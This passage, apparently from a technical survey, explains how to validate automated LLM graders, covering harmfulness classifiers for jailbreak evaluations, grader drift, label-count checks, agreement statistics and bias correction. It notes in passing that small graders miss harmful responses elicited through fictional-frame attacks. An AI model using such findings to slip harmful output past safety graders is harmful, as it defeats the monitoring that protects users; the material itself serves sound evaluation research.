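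The classifier scored 0.896 out of 1 on its developers' own benchmark, which tests whether a grader scores harmful responses above harmless ones. ROUGE scored 0.823, and GPT-4o with nearly the same instructions scored 0.786. The classifier had an advantage because it shares a definition of harm with the benchmark. A fairer test used human labels from HarmBench, a separate safety benchmark. The classifier agreed with people on 82.9% of responses, compared with 82.5% for HarmBench's own 13-billion-parameter classifier. So a few hundred well-chosen training examples can be enough to match an established classifier nearly twice the size.

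### Stronger models, weaker models and unseen questions

The models that a grader assesses keep improving after the grader's training ends. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Each test item was a pair of responses from one model, one correct and one incorrect, and the grader had to pick the correct one.

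The responses came from two groups of models. The weaker group, mostly older models such as Gemma 2 9B, solved 17 to 26% of the problems. The stronger group, which included Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42 to 50%. Singh and colleagues trained separate graders on each group's responses, using about 70,000 pairs each time.

To create the training data, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each pair several times and explain its verdicts, then used the answer key to sort them into right and wrong. They compared three training methods: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the grader to imitate the right explanations; direct preference optimisation, which teaches it to prefer a right explanation to a wrong one; and a combination of the two. The table gives the combined method's results on problems that were not in the training data. A verdict counted as correct only if the grader picked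 the right response with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Grader | Training data | Accuracy on weaker models' responses | Accuracy on stronger models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | Weaker models | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| | Stronger models | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | Weaker models | 56.7% | 53.3% |
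| | Stronger models | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| | Weaker models | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| | Stronger models | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Three models were each fine-tuned with three training methods on weaker models' responses, and all nine resulting graders were less accurate on stronger models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. That drop overstates the effect of outdated training, because stronger models' mistakes are also harder to spot. The same models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points without fine-tuning.

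Comparing old graders with retrained ones gives a cleaner measure. Graders retrained on the stronger models' responses judged those responses more accurately than graders trained on the weaker models' responses in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the weaker models' responses, the retrained graders' accuracy was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old graders'. A team can therefore replace an old grader with a retrained one and lose little accuracy when it regrades older systems. If it cannot retrain, the old grader is still much better than an untrained model.

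Continuing to train the old grader on new responses takes less compute than training one from scratch. Singh and colleagues describe this as a more balanced way to adapt, but in their results training from scratch improved accuracy more. With direct preference optimisation, continued training raised the three graders' accuracy on the stronger models' responses by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while training from scratch raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. The continued training was shorter, which may account for some of the difference.

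New questions reduced the graders' accuracy more than new models did. Singh and colleagues tested graders on fresh responses to questions from the training data and on responses to questions the graders had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. The untrained models were about equally accurate on both sets, so the graders had probably memorised something about the training questions, such as their answers. Memorisation is useful for a benchmark whose questions never change, but accuracy measured on familiar questions will overstate the grader's accuracy on new ones.

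The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They were at most 1.8 points on stronger models' responses and 4.5 points on unseen questions.

### When the attack, the model or the topic changes

Harmfulness classifiers face more abrupt changes, and Schwinn and colleagues describe three. An attack can distort a response into text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The model under test may write differently from the models that produced the training responses. Topics also differ in difficulty. For example, subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

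To measure the effect, Schwinn and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using five attack methods, one of which was to ask directly. People labelled 6,642 of the responses. The researchers then tested four fine-tuned graders on 2,746 of these, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every combination of model and attack.

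The four graders' average accuracy was below 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On undisguised requests, for instance, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% on responses written by Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on those written by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy also depended on the request, and the average rose to 70% when only the 41 easiest to grade were kept. A different threshold would not have helped much. The JailJudge grader's AUROC on Llama's responses, for example, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks.

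The way Schwinn and colleagues selected responses explains part of this result. People labelled only responses that another fine-tuned classifier had flagged as harmful, and they judged 1,437 of the 6,642 to be harmful. This selection removed the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and kept thousands of harmless responses that the first classifier had wrongly flagged. It also left out any harmful responses that classifier had missed. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to a deliberately difficult set.

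The same HarmBench classifier did much better on a broader sample. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found that it agreed with human labels on 88.3% of 400 responses, which included refusals. The best of five prompted methods, all running on a 27-billion-parameter model, reached 92.3%. Graders were less precise on a second set, which contained no refusals. One prompted method correctly labeled 85.5% of those responses, but only 65% of the responses it flagged were harmful.

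A grader can have high overall agreement and still be near chance on hard cases. For example, a grader that correctly labels 800 plain refusals and half of 200 harder responses has an agreement rate of 90%, but the attack success rate depends almost entirely on those 200 responses.

Other audits also found that graders' errors were uneven. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a system of three graders agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 responses but missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. The miss rate was 11.4% for attacks on cybersecurity topics and 33% for those on biology. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared a grader with human checks for 12 models and found that agreement was lowest for the models most vulnerable to attack. The grader's confidence was only weakly related to its agreement with people, so it was a poor guide to which grades were wrong. The check covered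 only about 80 responses per model, and the most vulnerable models were also small ones that wrote many unclear replies.

When errors are this uneven, a difference between two models' attack success rates may come partly from the grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that statistical corrections for grader error can also fail when the data change.

### When a grader never uses one of its labels

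Many evaluators grade safety tests by prompting a small general-purpose model instead of using a trained classifier. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) compared eight prompted graders, small and large, on the same four sets of 900 responses, although two of the larger ones graded only two of the sets. The graders could label each response "refuse", "evasive" (no refusal, but no usable harmful information either), "comply" or "gibberish". The reference grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its label decided by a majority of three verdicts. The table shows how some of the graders labelled one set of responses, from Gemma 3 12B.

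| Grader | Refuse | Evasive | Comply | Gibberish | Agreement with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 78.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 | 73.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 0 | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 0 | 87.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 | 87.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 0 | 87.7% |

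Llama 3.1 8B never used the label "comply", so an evaluator relying on it would report that no attack succeeded. Of the 128 responses that the reference grader labelled "comply", it labelled 96 "evasive" and 32 "refuse". It still agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of all responses, because most responses were refusals. At least 618 of the 702 matches must have been refusals, and a program that labelled everything "refuse" would have agreed on 71.6% of responses.

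The true success rate was probably higher than even the reference grader's 14%. Human readers checked a small sample, which gave an estimate of 28% for the whole set, with a wide margin of error.

Bin Safi proposes a check that needs no human labels, which is to publish how often each grader used each label. Even for a single grader, 180 "evasive" labels next to no "comply" labels are a reason to read some of the evasive responses. With several graders, a simple rule can flag the problem:

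1. Leave out of the comparison any grader that agrees with the reference no more often than the most common label alone would.
2. For each label, find the grader that used it second most often. Continue only if that grader applied it to at least 10% of responses.
3. Flag any grader that used the label no more than a third as often.

The second-highest count for "comply" in the table is 161, but Bin Safi's full list also includes Claude Opus 5, with 179, which raises the second-highest count to 164 and puts the cut-off at about 55. The rule therefore flags Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, and it passes Llama 3.3 70B, which has 67. Using the second-highest count prevents one grader that overuses "comply" from making the others look deficient. In another set, for example, ALLaM 2 7B labelled 435 responses "comply", while the reference grader labelled 152.

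The rule cannot detect the failure when the label is rare. In the fourth set, the second-highest count for "comply" was 77 of 900 responses, below the 10% minimum, so the rule did not apply. But Llama 3.1 8B gave that label to only 2 of the 41 responses that the reference grader labelled "comply".

The wording of the instructions may help explain why the small graders labelled harmful answers "evasive". The instructions describe evasive responses as retreating into fiction, role play or educational overviews, and some attacks ask for harmful content in those forms. The instructions also told graders to judge substance over form, but the small graders seem to have responded to the form. In this set, 15 of the "comply" responses came from attacks that used a fictional frame, and none of the three small graders labelled any of them "comply".

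Model size alone did not predict the failure. Of the 128 "comply" responses, Qwen3 8B recognised 42, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size, recognised none. Llama 3.3 70B recognised 60. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b recognised 119, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b recognised 121. gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 8B models use. Bin Safi withdrew an earlier ranking of graders by size because of this result.

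One possible explanation is that the gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before answering, while the small graders that failed replied with a single word. Bin Safi did not test whether having the small graders reason first would help. Bin Safi also did not test fine-tuned safety classifiers, but expects them to avoid the problem because training teaches them where one label ends and the next begins. An evaluator can check whether they do by counting their labels too.

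## Checking a grader against people or a stronger model

Counting a grader's labels can reveal one that it never uses, but an evaluator needs reference labels to find out whether the others are right. A full check takes five steps:

1. Draw a sample of responses from every system the evaluation will compare, with enough examples of any rare label.
2. Have at least three people label each response independently.
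3. Measure how closely those people agree with each other.
4. Run the grader on the same responses, with the prompt and settings that the evaluation will use.
5. Report its errors separately for each label and for each evaluated system.

An evaluator who changes the grader's prompt after seeing the results needs new labelled responses for the final check, because the old ones were used to tune the prompt.

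### Kappa and Youden's J

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement rate with the rate that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement rate and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement to expect if both sides kept their overall label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. In the earlier table of 100 invented responses, the grader passed 62% and 60% were truly correct. Chance would produce matching "correct" labels on 0.62 × 0.60 = 37.2% of responses and matching "incorrect" labels on 0.38 × 0.40 = 15.2%, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 52.4%. The observed agreement of 86% gives a kappa of (0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.71.

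Youden's J uses only the grader's two accuracy rates:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

For the same table, J is 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70.

Cohen's kappa and Youden's J are both 0 for a grader that gives every response the same label. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are negative and the grader always answers "negative". Its agreement rate is 90%, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so J, which is their sum minus 1, is also 0.

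J also relates the grader's scores to the true difference between two systems. The difference in scores will be, on average, J times the difference in true rates, provided that the grader makes the same kinds of error on both systems. In the earlier example, the grader passed 95% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, so J was 0.65 and a true gap of 10 points shrank to 6.5.

Unlike J, kappa depends on how common each label is. If the grader with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity grades 1,000 responses of which only 50 are positive, J is still 0.70, but kappa falls from 0.71 to 0.25. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to kappa for this reason and recommend choosing graders by J or by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives the same ranking.

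In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violate a safety policy. Grader A catches 76% of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the other responses. Grader B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher agreement rate (90% against 85%), and its F1 and kappa, calculated from the counts, are also slightly higher. But A's J is 0.61 and B's is 0.49, so A preserves more of any real difference between systems. In 100,000 simulated choices among three graders, choosing by J selected the grader that was best at ranking systems 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the agreement rate and 62% for F1.

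A grader with a higher J can still be the worse choice, because false flags add random noise to a score. In another example, 20% of responses are violations, and Collot and colleagues prefer a grader with 25% sensitivity and 97.5% specificity (J = 0.225) to one with 20% sensitivity and 100% specificity (J = 0.20). The first grader flags 7% of responses and the second flags 4%. The first grader's extra noise outweighs its larger J, so it would need about a third more responses to detect the same small difference between two systems. Evaluators should therefore publish sensitivity and specificity alongside J. Kappa still suits comparisons between two people, where neither is the standard for the other.

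### How many responses to label, and which ones

An agreement rate measured on a sample has a margin of error of about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of responses. For 85% agreement on 100 responses this is 7 points, so the true figure could easily be 78% or 92%. Two graders that score 83% and 87% on such a sample may be equally good.

The margin for sensitivity is often much wider, because only the positive responses count towards it. If a sample of 100 contains 10 positives and the grader finds 9, its sensitivity could be from about 60% to 98%. This range comes from Wilson's formula, which is more reliable than the one above for small samples. Measuring a sensitivity near 90% to within 10 points takes about 35 positives, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 140. If 5% of responses are positive, a random sample would need about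 700 responses for the 10-point margin and 2,800 for the 5-point margin.

Finding positives takes fewer labels when people look where positives are likely to be, such as among the responses the grader flagged. The evaluator then has to weight the results. Suppose a grader flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses. People label 200 of the flagged responses and find that 150 are truly positive. They also label 200 of the 9,000 unflagged responses and find 4 positives.

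| | Raw counts from the sample | Weighted to all 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged | 150 | 750 |
| Positives missed | 4 | 180 |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 81% |
| Negatives flagged | 50 | 250 |
| Negatives cleared | 196 | 8,820 |
| Specificity | 80% | 97% |

The grader misses a fifth of the positives, but the raw counts make it look as if it misses almost none. The weighted figure is uncertain because it depends on just four missed positives. Allowing for chance in that count alone, the sensitivity could be from 62% to 91%. Labelling more of the unflagged responses would narrow this range.

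The right sample size depends on the decision. In the simulations by Collot and colleagues, adding labels helped evaluators choose the better grader until there were about 1,000 or 2,000, and made little difference after that. About 100 responses can be enough to test whether a grader is roughly as good as a person, but not to measure how often it misses something rare.

### How closely people agree with each other

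The two physicians who labelled items for *JHealthBench-L* agreed on 75.6% of them. A grader that matches one of them 75% of the time may therefore be doing as well as another physician. Without several labels per response, an evaluator can't tell whether a low agreement rate reflects a poor grader or a difficult question.

The grader and individual people have to be compared against the same kind of reference. Evaluators often measure how well a grader agrees with the median of several people's scores, then compare the result with how well individual people agree with each other. This favours the grader, because a median is less noisy than one person's score. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, instead set aside each person in turn and measure how well that person agrees with the median of the others.

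They applied this to three software-engineering benchmarks. In one, six people rated how well each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on a change to code) explained the reason for the change. He and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles more than two raters and ordered scores. As with kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

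| Comparison | All 400 messages | The 200 on which people differed most |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Based on the first two rows, GPT-4 appears better than people, especially on the contested messages. Compared with the third row, it is slightly worse overall, and its small lead on the contested messages could be due to chance.

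Selecting contested items also makes a grader look better than it is, because the raters whose disagreement determined the selection will agree poorly on those items, and anyone else will look good by comparison. On the code summaries whose content people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 higher than a set-aside person's. He and colleagues then put a person in the grader's place and used the remaining two raters' disagreement to decide which summaries were contested. That person led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. Measured the same way, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

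Over all items, the best grader from each original benchmark scored below the held-out human rater on all nine combinations of task and criterion, although the gap on code readability could be due to chance. He et al. also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which were not consistently better than the older graders. So a small grader that falls short of human agreement on subjective ratings like these may not be much worse than a large one.

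### Which people supply the labels

High agreement among people doesn't guarantee that their labels measure what the evaluator wants. The SummEval benchmark contains 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each summary on four qualities, including coherence and relevance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used Qwen2.5 models of six sizes to score the same summaries. The scores from the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores, depending on the quality, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' scores.

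The average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 for the 0.5B model to 0.55 for the 32B model, while the correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' average scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the 32B model did, so a better grader would not have closed this gap.

Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random, and the average scores of both the crowdworkers and the experts were sound by a standard reliability measure. But the crowdworkers' scores depended partly on the news article and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary. The system accounted for about 1% of the variation in their scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18 to 34% for the experts.

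Narayanan suggests this last calculation as an easy check on human labels. If people's scores don't distinguish the systems at all, a grader that reproduces them won't either. But sound labels would also fail the check if the systems really were equally good. The check also can't explain why the groups differed. The experts scored in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, so part of the difference may come from the procedure rather than from expertise.

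### Responses with more than one reasonable label

People may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they understand the criterion differently. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that people may also disagree because they have to pick one label when they think more than one is reasonable, such as both "toxic" and "not toxic" for a comment.

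Forcing people to choose a single label for ambiguous items can make the worse of two graders look better. Suppose that 20 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 60 are clearly harmless and 20 could reasonably go either way, and that people label all of the ambiguous ones "not toxic". Grader X labels every clear comment correctly but calls the ambiguous ones toxic, so it agrees with people on 80% of comments. Grader Y mislabels 10 of the 20 clearly toxic comments but matches people on all the others, so its agreement rate is 90%.

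Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as graders of toxicity in online comments. The grader selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed a comment to have several reasonable labels.

To fix this, evaluators can ask people to mark every label they consider reasonable, and count the grader wrong only when its label is not among them. When there are two labels, an "either" option has the same effect. This makes the check of the grader fairer, but the system's score still depends on how the grader labels ambiguous responses. Using X would give a toxicity rate of 40% and using Y would give 10%, while the people's labels give 20%. Evaluators should therefore also publish the share of ambiguous responses.

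### The alternative annotator test

Agreement measures don't say how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the question into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer: is the grader at least as good a choice as another person from the same pool? The test needs at least three people and, in their experience, 50 to 100 responses. It works as follows:

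1. Set one person aside. For each response, count how many of the other people gave the same label as the grader, and how many gave the same label as the person set aside.
2. Compute the share of responses on which the grader did at least as well as the person, *ρ*<sup>grader</sup>, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the grader, *ρ*<sup>person</sup>. Ties count towards both.
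3. Test whether the grader's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus a margin *ε*:

$$\rho^{\text{grader}} > \rho^{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin allows for the fact that a grader costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The choice of margin can decide the result. Suppose the person matches the others better on 15 of 100 responses, the grader does on 12, and they tie on 73. Counting ties for both, the shares are 0.88 for the person and 0.85 for the grader. The grader wins comfortably with a margin of 0.2 but not with 0.1, because a sample of 100 can't rule out a real gap larger than 0.1.

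Calderon and colleagues ran six models on ten sets of human labels. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini passed on six sets, the same number as the much more expensive GPT-4o. The two small open models could process only eight of the sets. Meta's model passed on three and Mistral's on one. No model passed on summary quality with the plain prompt, but GPT-4o-mini usually did when the prompt included four worked examples.

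The basic test is weak when one label is rare. Suppose 10 of 200 responses are positive and a grader always answers "negative". A careful person finds 9 of the 10 positives and wrongly flags 4 negatives, while the other people label everything correctly. The person does better than the grader on 9 responses and worse on 4, a net advantage of only 2.5 percentage points, so the grader wins the comparison even with the strictest of the three margins. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced labels, which evaluators should use whenever the label of interest is rare.

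### A test for labels from changing groups of people

In many projects different people label different responses, so an evaluator can't set one person aside across the whole sample. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, solve this by working with each response's labels, whoever gave them. Their test draws a random sample of the responses and three human labels for each, and computes Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the grader's and computes alpha again. It repeats this hundreds of times, and the grader passes if at least 95% of the repetitions satisfy

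$$1 - \alpha_{\text{mixed}} < 1.1\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

Swapping in the grader must not raise disagreement by more than 10%. Because alpha corrects for chance, a grader that always gives the most common label scores poorly. If 5% of responses are positive and people agree perfectly, swapping in such a grader lowers alpha from 1 to 0.48.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 sets of text, images, audio and video, though not every model could process every set. The table shows some of the results. A set counts as passed if the model passed with any of up to five prompting methods.

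| Grader | Sets passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 of 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 of 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2 of 17 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5 of 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 of 12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 12 |

Google's cheap Flash-Lite did nearly as well as the much larger model in the same family, but the smallest open models rarely passed. These results somewhat overstate how well the models did, because each had several attempts. Across all models, 47% of combinations passed with the best prompt and 35% with the default one.

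Whether a grader passed depended at least as much on the task as on the model. Every text model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about loneliness, even though people agreed almost perfectly on that set (alpha 0.90). In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, the grader's label raised agreement, so a grader can perform better than a single person.

One set of images came with an answer key, so it could be used to check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

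Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, because the test allows a wider margin when people disagree more. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also found that a grader can follow the majority and pass while failing to represent a smaller group with a different view. If that group matters, the evaluator can run the test separately on the group's labels.

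### Repeatability and correctness

Running a grader twice on the same responses is much easier than collecting human labels, but a grader can make the same mistakes both times. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 short responses three times each. Llama gave the same score out of 100 all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen for 92.3%. Nine people also scored every response. Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen's had a correlation of 0.340 and were 10 points too high.

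Disagreement among people can't explain this, because their scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. The type of question explains some of it, since both graders' correlations were much higher on factual questions (0.59 and 0.68) than on reasoning questions (0.08 and 0.13). All the responses came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so the correlations may not hold for current systems.

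The same split appears in *Reliability without Validity*, which covers about 541,000 judgements by 21 models. Its repeatability tests scored agreement between runs, with 1 meaning identical verdicts. Qwen3 8B scored 0.98 on JudgeBench, the set of difficult response pairs, the highest of any model tested. But it changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs when the two responses swapped places, and its kappa against the correct answers was only 0.29. Gemini 3.1 Pro was equally repeatable, but changed its verdict on only 2% of pairs and had a kappa of 0.84.

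These tests used a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose its most probable output every time, so high repeatability is almost automatic. Repeatability is still worth checking because low repeatability is a sure sign of a problem, but it can't replace a comparison with correct labels.

The study also shows why one benchmark is not enough. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench's human preferences and 20th on JudgeBench. The study recommends, at minimum, reporting kappa, swapping response positions, repeating each run at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

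On MT-Bench, the study's agreement rates exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every model. Much of this gap must come from how the study handled ties, although the study attributes it to chance agreement. The agreement rates leave out the pairs that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and an 85% agreement rate would give a kappa of 0.78, not the reported figure of about 0.48.

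### Using a stronger model as the reference

Evaluators often check a small grader against a strong model instead of people. This measures how well the small grader agrees with the strong one, which can be very different from how well it agrees with people.

Suppose there are two possible labels, the small and strong graders agree on 90 of 100 responses, and the strong grader agrees with people on 85. The small grader then differs from the strong one on 10 responses, and the strong one differs from people on 15. Let *k* be the number of responses on which both of these disagreements occur. With only two labels, the small grader must agree with people on those *k* responses, since both have the label that the strong grader rejected. It disagrees with people wherever exactly one of the two disagreements occurs:

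$$(10 - k) + (15 - k) = 25 - 2k$$

If *k* is 0, the small grader repeats all 15 of the strong grader's errors, adds 10 of its own, and agrees with people 75% of the time. Agreement rises to 95% if *k* is 10, because every disagreement with the strong grader then corrects an error. If the disagreements were unrelated to the strong grader's errors, *k* would average 1.5 and agreement would be 78%.

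The lower part of the range is more likely when models make the same mistakes. Tiwari's two graders correlated with each other at 0.531, well above either's correlation with people. In the jailbreak experiment described earlier, the reference model judged 14% of attacks successful, while a small human check suggested 28%. A small grader that matched the reference model perfectly would also have reported 14%.

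The range narrows as the two graders agree more often. If they agree on 99% of responses, the small grader's agreement with people must lie between 84% and 86%, so a team that has already validated the strong grader on the same kind of response can rely on that result. At 90%, people still need to label some responses. They can label one sample where the graders agree and another where the graders differ, since checking only the disagreements would miss every error the graders share. The evaluator can then weight the results as in the example of flagged responses.

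### Errors by label and by evaluated system

A grader can work well on one system and barely work on another, and a single figure for the whole sample can hide this difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J separately for answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen2.5's answers |
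|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.76) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) |

Mistral Large was hardly better than guessing at grading Gemma 3's biology answers. If a new version of Gemma 3 were 10 percentage points more accurate on these questions, the grader's score would rise by about 1 point. An evaluator who had checked the grader only on Qwen2.5's answers would have expected a rise of nearly 4 points.

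Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between them, both with confidence intervals. For Mistral Large in mathematics, the interval for the difference runs from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero but also differences large enough to distort a comparison. Failing to find a difference therefore doesn't show that a grader treats two systems alike. Showing that takes more labels, with enough positive and negative responses from each system.

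## How grading errors distort a score and how to correct it

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the score the grader will report for any true score, and can reverse the calculation to correct a reported score. This correction works well when the evaluator has enough reference labels from the system under test, but it can make a comparison much worse when the labels come from a different system.

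### The reported score

Let *θ* be the true share of correct responses and *p* the share that the grader passes. The grader passes most of the correct responses and some of the incorrect ones:

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta) = J\theta + (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues use a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as their main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its J is 0.6, so it reports these scores:

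| True score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The grader overstates scores below 0.75 and understates scores above it. At exactly 0.75, its errors cancel out because it wrongly passes 30% of the incorrect quarter of answers and wrongly fails 10% of the correct three-quarters, each of which is 7.5% of all answers.

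Grading more responses doesn't reduce this error. For a true score of 0.60, 1,000 graded responses give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.69, and 100,000 give a narrower interval around the same wrong value. Lee and colleagues simulated this grader at 21 true scores. At all but a few of them, the usual interval almost never contained the true score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) found the same problem with real responses, where intervals around the raw scores of a small grader, GPT-4.1-nano, contained the reference average in none of 50 repetitions.

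### When errors differ between systems

Equal error rates only shrink the difference between two systems, by a factor of J, but unequal ones can reverse the order.

Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and the grader gives it a score of 0.66, as in the table. System B is right only 55% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the grader's specificity on them is 0.5. The grader then gives system B a score of 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.72 and ranks it above system A.

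The grader bias for each system is

$$b = (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta) - (1 - \text{sensitivity})\,\theta$$

and the error in the comparison is the difference between the two biases. Here the bias is 0.06 for A and 0.17 for B, so a true lead of 0.05 for A becomes a deficit of 0.06.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied grading errors that may differ between prompts. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, then received follow-up prompts that put different kinds of pressure on them. An automatic pipeline labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim, using fixed rules and a model grader for ambiguous cases. Another language model, Mistral Large 3, provided the reference labels.

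On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the pipeline's F1 was 0.916, but it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the sound responses under one prompt and 33.3% under another. These rates are imprecise because there were only 48 responses per prompt, and the differences among prompts were not statistically significant.

A comparison on 300 matched cases is better evidence. In the pipeline's grades, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral prompt. In the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The pipeline overstated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction, so a grader can be good enough for one comparison in a study but not for another.

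### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the first formula for *θ* gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \frac{\hat p + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}$$

The hats mark estimates. For system A, the reported 0.66 becomes (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, and this adds uncertainty. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

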